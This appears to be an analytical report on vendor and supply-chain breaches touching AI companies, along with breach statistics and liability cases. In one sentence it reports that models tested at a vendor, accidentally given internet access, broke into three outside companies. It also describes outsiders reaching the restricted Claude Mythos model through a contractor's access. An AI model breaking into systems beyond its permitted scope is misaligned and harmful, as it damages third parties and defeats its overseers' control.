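Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, traced its breach to LiteLLM, a free open-source library that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. An AI developer that hires Mercor has no contract with the volunteers and companies whose code Mercor's programmers download, whereas Target had chosen its refrigeration contractor.

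The attack began with Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy and used it to obtain the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a Python library. On March 27, 2026, the group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library. One ran its hidden code when a program loaded LiteLLM, and the other ran it whenever any Python program started on the same system. Both collected passwords, API keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers.

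The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. The Next Web reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, an average of about 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been older versions or automatic repeats, but at that volume it is plausible that the attack affected a great many companies.

Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A spokesperson said the company had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were working on it. Mercor did not answer specific questions about an extortion group calling itself Lapsus$, which said it had the company's data.

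Most of what is known about the stolen files comes from that group. It claimed to have as much as four terabytes and published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's own finding but then attributes the figures to court filings and the hackers, so it is safer to treat them as the hackers' claim. The listed amounts add up to roughly the total, so the claim is at least consistent.

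It is also unclear how the group got the data. Nolan cites researchers at the security firm Wiz, who thought TeamPCP had recently begun to collaborate with Lapsus$. If so, TeamPCP may have passed on credentials that the tampered library had collected. Nolan describes Lapsus$ as an older group known for social engineering and phishing, but it is unproven whether the people who claimed the Mercor data belonged to the original group.

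The files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers, a number that also appears in a lawsuit against Mercor. Outside workers were among the likely victims because Mercor recruits thousands of experts online, has to check their identities, and seems to have kept the recordings and documents from those checks. In the Okta and Uber breaches of 2022, by contrast, attackers used outside workers' accounts and devices to get in.

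The Mercor breach may also have exposed clients' criteria for selecting data, their rules for labelling it and their training strategies, according to The Next Web, which cited a report in Wired. Instructions for people who write training data can reveal the skills a developer is trying to improve and how it judges an answer. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to the same report, but made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating and had not paused its projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly by April 4.

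Meta's pause suggests that the company took the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence that Meta's training methods leaked, because a client has good reason to stop sending material to a breached vendor before knowing what the attackers took. Neither article identifies a client's training instructions among the published samples. Mercor therefore more likely lost personal data than training methods, though it may have lost both.

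Mercor worked for several competing clients at once, so one theft could expose them all. OpenAI's contracts limit work for rival labs by subcontractors' staff, which may keep workers from carrying ideas between clients but would not stop a thief from copying two clients' files out of one system. To prevent that, the vendor would need to store each client's material separately and protect it with different credentials.

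### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws, and gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

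Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment, presumably the systems the vendor's staff used to work with Anthropic's models. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic's statement did not confirm that unauthorised users had used Mythos.

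Bloomberg had good evidence that the group used Mythos, because members supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration. How they got in is less certain, since Anthropic did not address it in its statement. They reportedly guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group made the guess using information hackers had taken from Mercor. If this is right, the Mercor breach helped outsiders misuse another vendor's access less than two weeks later.

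A correct address should not be enough to use a restricted model, because the server would normally require credentials too. The contractor's credentials were probably valid in the vendor's environment, which then accepted them for a model the contractor was not supposed to use. If so, a list of permitted models for each account would have stopped the group even if it knew the exact address.

The contractor had some authorised access and so fits the definition of an insider, but the reported motive was curiosity, not money. Bloomberg reported that the group was not using the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the problem from the report, although it may have suspected something earlier without saying so.

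David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak "bound to happen". He may be right about the numbers, but the person who reportedly helped the group worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, apparently not for an approved company. Lindner's claim that China must already have got in is speculation, because a few enthusiasts getting in with a contractor's help is little evidence that a foreign government has done so.

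The group was able to use a model, but the reports do not suggest that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could revoke the group's access, though it could not take back answers the group had already saved.

Anthropic later disclosed a different problem at a vendor that tested its models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company*. A "misunderstanding" left the models being tested with internet access, and they broke into three outside companies. The reported failure exposed those companies' systems, not Anthropic's data or weights.

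### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks AI is a vendor with more than 10,000 customers, which use it to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to train models of their own. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Later that month, an intruder broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on October 24 used that access to enter the machines and run an unauthorised program.

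Fireworks AI expanded its description of the damage over a month. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the companies' notices, summarises both of its bulletins. In the first, Fireworks said that the intruder had reached API keys and other secrets that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model. It had no evidence then of access to customers' models or datasets, though a company may not have looked everywhere in the first days of an investigation. On November 9, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it added account and billing information to the list and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights.

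Fireworks blamed the early October intrusion on a criminal group that makes money by stealing access to AI models. It is less clear who carried out the later one. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Fireworks' statement that "the unauthorized third party" used the cloud provider, wording that could refer to the same intruder. But Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article, reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible. David notes that the company also has not explained how anyone obtained its internal credentials.

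An anonymous person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the October 24 breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks said the breach affected a "limited number of customer accounts" and that it had notified all of them. Both accounts can be true because a few customer accounts can hold many files.

Fireworks says it detected the October 24 intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since October 25. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin, also reports that Fireworks found no evidence that anyone accessed customers' prompts or the models' answers. By default, the service that handles these requests does not store them. The datasets and secrets were at greater risk because customers had stored them with Fireworks for reuse. The company temporarily stopped letting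 customers upload and download datasets themselves.

The clients' notices supply some of the missing dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who supplied the date |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds the misuse of its credentials | Fireworks |
| October 7 | An intruder uses stolen credentials to reach Uber's data | Uber |
| October 9 | Fireworks warns Uber | Uber |
| October 24 | An intruder enters Fireworks' research machines | Fireworks |
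| October 29 | A tampered add-on appears in Cursor's marketplace | Cursor |
| November 2 | Fireworks first warns Notion | Notion |
| November 6 | Fireworks warns Notion that customer data may be involved | Notion |
| November 9 | Fireworks publishes its wider findings | Fireworks |
| November 10 | Uber files notices with state attorneys general | Uber |

David points out that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three clients' losses. Uber's date fits the misuse of credentials in early October, but Cursor and Notion do not say in their notices when the intruder obtained their key or data.

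### The driving licences at Uber

The intruder used the provider's stolen credentials to enter a cloud storage account that Uber had created for the provider. The intruder then opened images of driving licences and extracted information including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people in the United States, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). An earlier count of at least 7,870, in Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), covered only three states.

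In its California notice, Uber attributed the breach to compromised credentials at a service provider, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Bureau of AI reports that Uber confirmed the provider was Fireworks, and that Uber had found no misuse of the data so far.

Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. This explanation is incomplete, because a company can also monitor for unusual use of valid credentials. In 2022, Okta detected activity on a support engineer's account from a new location. But the intruder at Uber may have worked from Fireworks' own computers. The location would then have looked normal, and only the number of images opened might have stood out.

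Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on October 6 and began to contain it, but the intruder used them on Uber's data the next day. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut the connection. Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026) reports that by October 13 the investigation had established that the intruder had reached Uber's data. Fireworks may not have known on October 6 which clients were in danger, but even a general warning could have led Uber to switch off the credentials in time.

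Uber said the stolen credentials did not give access to any of its other systems. In its 2022 breach, by contrast, the attacker had gone from one contractor's account into several employees' accounts and internal tools.

### From Cursor's training data to its users' computers

Cursor makes software in which AI agents help people write code. It had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage folder of traces, which are records of what the agents did in past sessions. Most of the traces came from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training.

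Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what happened after an intruder got hold of the key:

- The intruder copied the traces, a few of which contained credentials that Cursor had not removed.
- Those credentials led to several online tools that Cursor's staff used, where the intruder found old source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
- On October 29 the intruder used a stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code add-on in Cursor's marketplace, from which users install additions to the program.

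Cursor removed the copies after about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The add-on tried to create a permanent back door on the user's computer, but Cursor's *Security notice* said that mistakes in the malicious code made a crucial step fail unless the user had started Cursor with administrator rights. The add-on could still send the attacker details about the computer. Anthropic had not published the altered copies, and Cursor said they did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product.

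The key gave Fireworks read-only access to one folder, which was about as little as the job allowed. The intruder got much further because the files contained credentials. Coding agents often work with passwords and keys, so records of their work can include them unintentionally. Fewer than one in 10,000 Cursor customers had API credentials in the exposed traces, but that was enough to give the intruder a way into Cursor's own tools. A client company therefore has to search its data for secrets before sharing it with a vendor, as well as limit what the vendor can open.

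Cursor's disclosures also changed. In its October 29 notice, Cursor described the tampered add-on without connecting it to Fireworks. It identified one malicious version, 2.1.313, and said it had no evidence of a problem with other versions. Two weeks later it added 2.1.312, so some users who had followed the first notice would have needed to check again. It also gave a much fuller account of the intrusion and acknowledged that the incident involved "credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

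Cursor stopped using Fireworks to run models and deactivated its key. It also replaced all credentials used in its internal systems. Where it could, it restricted vendors' credentials to work only from their intended location. That restriction would stop a thief who copied a key to another computer, but not one who had taken over the vendor's own machine.

### The chat transcripts at Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to classify its customers' conversations with Notion AI. The results went into Insights, a feature that showed customers how they were using AI.

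According to Notion (2026), Fireworks first told the company on November 2 that a small set of data had been accessed. That set turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. On November 8 it confirmed the final dataset, in which Notion found real chat transcripts. The incident affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where its customers work.

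For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts did not include the name of the writer or the workspace. This should make the transcripts harder to exploit, but people mention names and projects in their chats and sometimes paste in passwords. Notion told customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any credentials they had entered.

Notion acted quickly after each warning, but could not tell its customers what the intruders had taken until Fireworks supplied the dataset. Okta had depended on Sitel in the same way in 2022. Deleting the data at Fireworks protected only what the intruders had not yet copied.

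Notion stressed that the incident "was not a breach of our systems", and OpenAI had said much the same about the Mixpanel breach. This distinction helps customers judge whether the rest of their data is safe, but it matters little to someone whose chat was stolen. Cursor accepted more responsibility in its notice, though it had less choice because the intruder had also entered Cursor's own tools.

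### Which kinds of assets the intruders reached

The evidence for each kind of loss differs a good deal, even within one breach:

| Incident | What outsiders reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Personal data | OpenAI's notice |
| Mercor | Personal data and possibly training methods | Mercor confirmed a breach; the contents rest on hackers' claims and press reports |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use of a model | A demonstration to Bloomberg; Anthropic confirmed an investigation |
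| Fireworks | Personal data, training data and incomplete weights | Notices from Fireworks and its clients |

The secrets stolen from Fireworks' customers do not fit neatly into any of these groups, because a stolen API key might give access to a model, a folder of personal data or another company's tools, and so lead to any of the other kinds of loss. The intruders apparently made a business of reselling access to models, so they may also have used customers' keys to run them, but the companies did not report this in their notices.

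No report on these incidents describes the theft of complete weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer. Fireworks is the only vendor involved that reported access to any weights. Its bulletin, as quoted by Claims Journal, lists "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" among the things affected.

"Incomplete" could mean part of a model's files or a full copy saved before training finished. A thief with only some of the files might be unable to run the model, but a copy saved midway through training would probably run, though less well than the final version. 杨 translates the phrase as unfinished weights, which fits the second meaning better, but a translation doesn't prove what Fireworks meant.

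A thief who stole the weights of an adapted open model would gain mainly the customer's changes, because the original weights are already public. Theft of the weights of a model trained from scratch would be a greater loss. The reports do not identify the customers, and neither Cursor nor Notion lists weights among its losses.

Fireworks linked the weights to the early October intrusion, in which the intruders misused its internal credentials, apparently to find access to models that they could sell. They may therefore have found the weights without setting out to steal them.

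## What share of data breaches involves a third party

The cases so far are unusually well documented, so they can't be used to estimate how common breaches through outside firms are. The most cited estimate comes from Verizon's annual report. In the 2026 edition, 48 percent of breaches involved a third party, up from 30 percent in the 2025 edition and 15 percent in the 2024 edition, as Security Management reported. The advisory firm Kroll published a higher figure, 69 percent, in October 2026, but that is a share of the people whose data leaked, not of breaches.

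Neither number measures how often attackers get in through a vendor's staff or logins, as they did in most of the earlier cases. Verizon's figure also covers flaws in software that companies bought and ran themselves, and these flaws may account for more than half of it.

### What Verizon counts as third-party involvement

Verizon calls an incident a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data, so an attack that just takes a website offline does not qualify. It counts a breach as third-party if a vendor's software, hosting or connection played a part. Software cases include back doors that attackers hide in a product before the client installs it, and hosting cases include thefts of the client's own account at the vendor.

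Verizon gives the Target breach as its example of a breach through a vendor's connection. Verizon also counts cases where vendors are deceived into handing over credentials, so the alleged calls to Clorox's help desk would fit. The chat transcripts stolen from Fireworks are an example of hosted data. The Capital One breach would probably count too, because Thompson used the bank's credentials to copy files that Amazon hosted.

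One breach can fall into two categories when one vendor has the connection that attackers use and another holds the data they take. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a program made by Salesloft, and used them to copy clients' records out of Salesforce, which hosts customer data.

Verizon's Alex Pinto defended including software flaws by arguing that a company's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable, according to Security Management. This makes sense for a company deciding which products to buy, but is less helpful for deciding how much access to give contractors, because nearly every company runs on software that someone else wrote. The remedies also differ, since installing an update can fix a software flaw but does not fix a contractor's stolen password. A headline such as PYMNTS's *30% of Data Breaches Involve Victims’ Third-Party Suppliers and Vendors* is accurate,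 but a reader could easily take it to mean that attackers entered through the suppliers' own staff or systems.

### Software flaws and vendors' logins

Verizon does not divide the 48 percent among software, hosting and connections, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The 2026 edition covers 22,625 breaches, so about 10,900 involved a third party. Verizon excluded breaches that employees caused through mistakes or misuse, then examined how attackers first got in for some 20,000 of the rest. Of those 20,000, 31 percent, or about 6,200, began with an exploited software flaw.

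Verizon puts the majority of these exploits in its software category. Flaws therefore account for 29 percent of third-party breaches (about 3,100) if that majority is just over half, and up to 57 percent if it is nearly all.

That leaves between 4,700 and 7,800 breaches, or 21 to 34 percent of the whole sample, for hosted data, vendors' connections and hidden back doors. This group includes breaches through vendors' people or logins, but Verizon's figures do not show how many there were. The estimate is crude because one breach can combine a software flaw with a stolen login. Still, 34 percent is a more realistic ceiling than 48 percent for the share of breaches in which a vendor's access or hosting, and not just its software, was the problem.

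The industry figures in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) also suggest that software flaws matter a great deal:

| Industry | Began with an exploited flaw | Involved a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 20% | 32% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 34% |
| Education | 34% | 40% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 61% |
| Public administration | 40% | 36% |
| Retail | 42% | 68% |

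Apart from public administration, the industries rank in the same order in both columns. Public administration probably differs because many of its breaches come from employees' mistakes and misuse. These breaches count towards the third-party percentage but presumably not towards the percentage for exploited flaws. Six industries are not much evidence, and one campaign can raise both percentages at once. In 2025, for example, an extortion group used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, to attack more than 100 organisations. Many were in education, and Verizon says the campaign also contributed to the third-party figure for healthcare.

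Verizon also recorded who carried out each breach in the same sample, and attributed 88 percent to outsiders and 12 percent to insiders. It describes breaches started by partners, such as vendors, as relatively uncommon. Since the other two shares add up to 100 percent, partners probably carried out about 1 percent or less. The third-party share rises to 48 percent when it includes every breach that involved a vendor, whoever carried it out.

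### What Kroll counted

*Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims* (Coker, 2026) reports that third-party breaches affected 69 percent of the individual victims in Kroll's data from June 2025 to June 2026. The data covers only breaches that Kroll handled, according to *Breach victims discover their data was held by companies they’ve never heard* (Pogorelec, 2026). Kroll's services include notifying people after a breach, so its data presumably includes many breaches that affected large numbers of people. Because the figure counts individual victims, it would leave out even a serious theft of source code if no personal data was exposed.

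In Kroll's other figures, an industry's share depends heavily on whether one counts breaches or victims. Technology companies suffered only 6 percent of the breaches but accounted for 60 percent of the victims, so their average breach affected more than 20 times as many people as the average breach in other industries. Financial companies had 20 percent of the breaches but 8 percent of the victims.

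Of the people affected by third-party breaches, 79 percent had their data exposed through a technology company. They make up about 55 percent of all victims, so roughly nine in ten victims of breaches at technology companies had not given their data to the company directly. A typical example would be a retailer's customers whose records were held by a software provider.

By coincidence, 69 percent of the security leaders Kroll surveyed for the same report said their organisation had suffered a breach in the past year. That figure covers breaches of every kind, not just those involving vendors.

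The main counts compare as follows:

| Count | Unit | Period | Sample | What qualifies | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 edition | Breaches | November 2023 to October 2024 | 12,195 breaches | A vendor's software, hosting or connection played a part | 30% (15% a year earlier) |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | Breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | 22,625 breaches | The same | 48% |
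| Verizon, 2026 edition, by culprit | Breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | 22,345 breaches with a known culprit | A partner started the breach | Probably 1% or less |
| Kroll | People | June 2025 to June 2026 | Breaches Kroll handled | An outside supplier exposed the person's data | 69% |

### How the same breaches can give 10 percent or 69 percent

Such figures can differ widely even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose that in one year attackers break directly into 90 companies and 10 vendors, and each vendor breach exposes the data of 20 clients.

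Vendors then account for 10 of the 100 intrusions, or 10 percent. But those 10 breaches affect 200 clients. Excluding the vendors, 290 companies have lost data, 200 of them (69 percent) through a vendor. The match with Kroll's figure is a coincidence, because Kroll counts people rather than companies.

Small changes to the example move the result a long way:

| Version of the example | Third-party cases | All cases | Share |
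|---|---|---|---|
| Original, counting intrusions | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Original, counting affected companies | 200 | 290 | 69% |
| One of the vendor breaches exposes 200 clients instead of 20 | 380 | 470 | 81% |
| Half of the vendors' clients never learn of the theft | 100 | 190 | 53% |
| The 200 clients include 40 repeats, which the count removes | 160 | 250 | 64% |
| A flaw in bought software caused 30 of the direct intrusions and counts as third-party; counting intrusions | 40 | 100 | 40% |
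| The same, counting affected companies | 230 | 290 | 79% |

Counting intrusions shows where attackers break in, while a company that wants to know how its own data is most likely to leak needs a count of affected companies. Both counts are valid, but a newspaper that compared 10 percent from one study with 69 percent from another would seem to report a sharp rise in vendor breaches, even though the events were identical.

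Verizon sorts its breaches by the victim's industry and size, so it presumably records each affected company separately. A campaign with 100 victims can then count as 100 breaches. Verizon's 48 percent is therefore closer to the count of affected companies in the example than to the count of intrusions.

### What the counts miss and what they count twice

Victims often do not find out how an attacker got a password. Verizon acknowledges this for the simpler web application attacks in its data, in which stolen credentials are the most common method. If a thief took a login from a contractor's computer and the client never traced the theft, the record would show stolen credentials and no third party.

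A flaw in a vendor's software is easier to recognise than the misuse of a vendor's login, because investigators can identify the product and often find other victims of the same attack. Breaches through vendors' logins therefore probably look rarer, relative to those through vendors' software, than they are. Some clients also never hear about a breach at their vendor, as may have happened to small businesses in the attack on ConnectWise's backup service.

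Double counting has the opposite effect. Pogorelec notes that attackers who exploited MOVEit, a file transfer program, reached some organisations through the organisations' own copies of the software and others through vendors that used it to handle their data. An organisation breached both ways could be counted twice. A count of people has the same problem, because a customer of two affected companies may receive two letters about one theft. It is unclear from the published accounts of Kroll's figures whether the company removes such duplicates.

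Some recorded victims may not exist. When Verizon compared the victims that ransomware gangs named publicly with the payments the gangs received, payments matched only about 9 percent of the typical gang's named victims, although 31 percent of ransomware victims in another part of Verizon's data had paid. Verizon suspects that gangs invent victims or recycle old ones to look successful, but notes that victims who pay quickly may never be listed, which would also lower the percentage. Verizon now collects more of its data from ransomware gangs' activity, so false claims could affect its totals, though it is unclear whether they would raise or lower the third-party share.

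Many of the firms behind these numbers sell security services, so they benefit if clients worry about their vendors. Verizon has a security consulting business. Its contributors include Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, which sell ratings of other companies' security, and Kroll, which sells breach response services. But the contributors also include the FBI, Britain's data protection regulator and several insurers, which have less to gain from a high number.

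Selection bias is probably a bigger problem than the firms' interest in selling their services. A firm that investigates breaches sees only those of the companies that hire it, which are likely to be large enough to afford the fee. Verizon combines data from many contributors so that their separate biases partly cancel out. Kroll uses only its own cases, so its biases aren't offset in this way, but a single firm can apply one definition consistently to cases it knows well.

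### Why the share more than tripled in two years

When Verizon (2026) announced the latest edition in May, it attributed the increase to companies' growing reliance on outside vendors and attackers' readiness to exploit it. Both explanations are plausible, but reliance on vendors almost certainly did not triple in two years. Chance does not explain the increase either, because the margin of error for the whole sample is less than one percentage point. However, that margin covers only random variation, not changes in where the data comes from.

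The number of breaches grew from 12,195 in the 2025 edition to 22,625 in the 2026 edition. Based on the published percentages, third-party breaches roughly tripled, from 3,700 to 10,900, while all others grew by 38 percent, from 8,500 to 11,800. About seven in ten of the additional breaches therefore involved a third party.

Verizon says it added contributors and improved its ability to collect data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns. Attackers in such campaigns often exploit one product or provider to reach many victims. Better data on these campaigns would raise the third-party share even if attackers' behavior had not changed from the year before.

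Regional figures fit this explanation. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 43 percent of breaches in the region with the most recorded breaches, and in 54, 69 and 74 percent in regions with progressively fewer. Where Verizon has few local sources, it may hear mainly about international campaigns. Companies in those regions may also depend more on foreign software and hosting, so the pattern is only suggestive.

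The percentage also rose because other kinds of breach made up a smaller share of the total. Mistakes, such as emails sent to the wrong person, accounted for 25 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2026. Deliberate misuse by insiders fell from 8 to 7 to 3 percent over the same editions. Few of these breaches are likely to involve a vendor. If none did, the third-party share of the remaining breaches would still have risen steeply, from 22 to 37 to 54 percent, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 3.2.

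Exploited software flaws explain a good part of the latest rise from 30 to 48 percent. They were the first step in 20 percent of the breaches Verizon analysed for the previous edition and 31 percent in this one. If every additional exploit counted as third-party, they could account for about 11 of the 18 points. Stricter checks on contractors alone would not address this part of the problem.

It is harder to tell how much a few very large breaches contributed. The Oracle campaign had more than 100 victims, a small part of the 7,200 additional third-party breaches. In November 2025, just after the period the 2026 edition covers, the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into the software company Gainsight and used its access to enter 285 clients' Salesforce accounts. It would take many campaigns of this size to produce the increase. A data theft on the scale of the Kaseya attack, which reached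 as many as 1,500 businesses, could alone make up almost 7 percent of the latest sample.

Better attribution may also have helped. When attackers announce which product or provider they used, whoever records the breach can mark it as third-party without a long investigation. Verizon does not estimate how many earlier breaches it would have marked this way with the same information.

A good test would be to recalculate the earlier years with the new contributors' data, or to follow only the contributors that supplied data in all three years. Verizon did something similar for ransom payments when it added several sources, revised the typical payments for 2023 and 2024, and found that the downward trend remained. Its discussion of third-party breaches includes no such check. The share has probably risen, because it still increases after the rough correction for mistakes and misuse. But how much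 of the remaining increase comes from a change in attackers' activity, and how much from Verizon seeing more of that activity, cannot be determined from the published data.

### Why none of the figures gives the risk per contractor

The share of breaches that involve a third party is a poor guide to the risk from any one vendor, because it leaves out the vendors that weren't involved in a breach. Suppose 1,000 companies have 100 vendors each, which makes 100,000 company-vendor relationships. In one year, 20 of the companies suffer a breach, 10 of them through a vendor. Half of the breaches involve a third party, but only one relationship in 10,000 leads to a breach.

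If the companies improve their own defences so that direct breaches fall from 10 to 2, while breaches through vendors stay at 10, the third-party share rises from 50 to 83 percent. This happens even though the vendors are no more dangerous and the companies as a group are safer.

To calculate the risk per contractor, researchers would need to know how many outside workers have logins, what those logins give access to and how long they stay active. Companies rarely publish even the number of outside workers with logins. Counting vendors would not be enough, because one vendor may have a single bookkeeper who can see invoices while another has thousands of agents who can access customers' accounts.

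Verizon counts some outside workers as insiders and others as partners, so its figures cannot show whether outside workers are more likely than employees to steal data. To find out whether attackers are more likely to succeed against outside workers, researchers would need to compare breaches per login for contractors and employees with similar access. None of the counts here allows that comparison.

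In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue recommends that companies estimate their own risk by starting with the breach patterns in their industry, then adjusting for their own history, the results of simulated attacks, and the controls they have in place. For contractors, this would mean listing every outside account, checking how many records each can open, and calling the help desk under a false name to see how often an agent resets the password.

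## Who paid and who was blamed after vendor breaches

A company can be held responsible for a vendor breach in four ways:

- A regulator fines it or orders it to improve its security.
- People whose data leaked sue it, usually together in a class action.
- A client company demands compensation from its vendor under their contract.
- Journalists, politicians or the other company blame it in public, which requires no proof.

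After a vendor breach, one company often takes the blame while another pays. Reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers focused on the outsourcing company TaskUs after the Coinbase breach, but Coinbase promised to refund the customers who had lost money.

### What the law asks of each company

Most of the customers' suits allege negligence. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty to take care and failed to do so, that the failure caused the harm, and that the harm can be measured in money. Causation is often the hardest part to prove after a data breach, because thieves may have found the same details in other leaks. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. California courts define it as a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from normal conduct.

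Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally refuse damages for negligence that caused only financial harm, with no injury or property damage. The idea is that people should divide such risks by contract, but a client company's customers usually have no contract with the vendor. *HR Software Loophole* (2026), a law article on vendors of personnel software, concludes that claims of this kind rarely overcome the rule.

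European and British data protection law distinguishes between a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A bank that hires a call centre is normally the controller, and the call centre is the processor. The controller must choose processors that offer adequate security, but processors also have their own duty to protect the data, and regulators can fine either company. If both are responsible for the harm, a victim can claim the full amount from either one, which can then recover the other's share. US federal law has no general equivalent, so the American cases depend much more on negligence and the wording of contracts.

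### How contracts divide the loss

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, typically when outsiders sue it. Cognizant, the outsourcer that ran Clorox's help desk, said in its February 2026 annual report that its indemnities can cover claims resulting from its gross negligence or from its breaking certain promises. But Cognizant generally pays only if the client gives it full control of the defence and any settlement. A client whose own customers are suing may be reluctant to let the vendor decide what to tell them.

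A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other. The law firm Barclay Damon quotes a contract in which Nuance, a maker of dictation software, accepted no liability for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses. For everything else, it limited its liability to what the customer had paid that year. The exceptions included fraud, criminal misconduct and physical injury.

Suppose a client pays a vendor $5 million a year, and a breach costs the client $20 million in repairs and $80 million in lost sales. Under terms like Nuance's, the client could recover at most $5 million of that $100 million. If the contract made an exception for gross negligence, and the client proved it, the client could claim the full amount. The two companies therefore have reason to argue about how serious the vendor's mistake was, even when they agree that it made one.

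### Target, Capital One and Okta

In 2017, Target agreed to pay $18.5 million, or about 45 cents for each stolen card account, to settle with the 47 states and the District of Columbia that had investigated its data breach. The settlement also required Target to change its own network. Fazio Mechanical Services, the refrigeration contractor whose login the attackers had used, was not a party to it. If Target privately demanded money from Fazio, it could not have expected much, because a small contractor could hardly have covered losses on this scale.

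Capital One's banking regulator fined the bank for its poor risk management. The bank also agreed to a $190 million settlement with its customers, or about $1.90 for each of the 100 million Americans affected. Two senators publicly blamed Amazon, which hosted the data. Customers sued both companies, and in 2020 the court let claims against Amazon go forward. The attacker, Paige Thompson, owes $40.7 million in restitution, which would take almost 3,400 years to pay at $1,000 a month.

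Okta punished its vendor, Sitel, by ending their contract. Okta itself had to defend against shareholders who accused it of misleading them. If Sitel also paid compensation, neither company disclosed it.

The published penalties and lawsuits over the Target, Capital One and Okta breaches mostly concern the client company. This makes sense for Target and Capital One, because each had left its own systems too open. It is less obvious for Okta, whose vendor was slow to pass on what investigators had found, although Okta could have checked its own logs much earlier.

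### One customer's award against Coinbase

Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase recorded $307 million in expenses for the data theft in the second quarter of 2025. In May, its chief executive had promised to reimburse any customers whom criminals had tricked "as a result of this incident". He did not say how Coinbase would decide which losses qualified.

Ashok Maini had lost about $329,000 in cryptocurrency in January 2024, after someone posing as a Coinbase representative took over his account. Coinbase did not reimburse him. Ruffalo (2025), in *Award of Arbitrator*, ordered the company to pay about $617,000:

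| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stolen cryptocurrency | $329,665 |
| Loss of use of the money and Coinbase's handling of the claim | $150,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $95,603 |
| Costs, if Maini supplied the invoices | $41,947 |

Ruffalo found Coinbase grossly negligent for choosing TaskUs and for sharing too much with it. He especially criticized Coinbase's decision to show customers' balances to support staff, which let criminals see whom to target. Coinbase offered no evidence that the staff needed this information. He rejected the company's attempts to present itself as a victim of TaskUs, because Coinbase had chosen the vendor and given it access.

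He also criticised Coinbase's fraud warnings. The company's own expert had investigated 50 to 60 account takeovers and testified that at least 95 percent involved a compromised email account. Coinbase nevertheless emailed its warnings to Maini and never phoned or texted him. This failure was unrelated to TaskUs, so Coinbase might have been liable even if every support agent had been honest.

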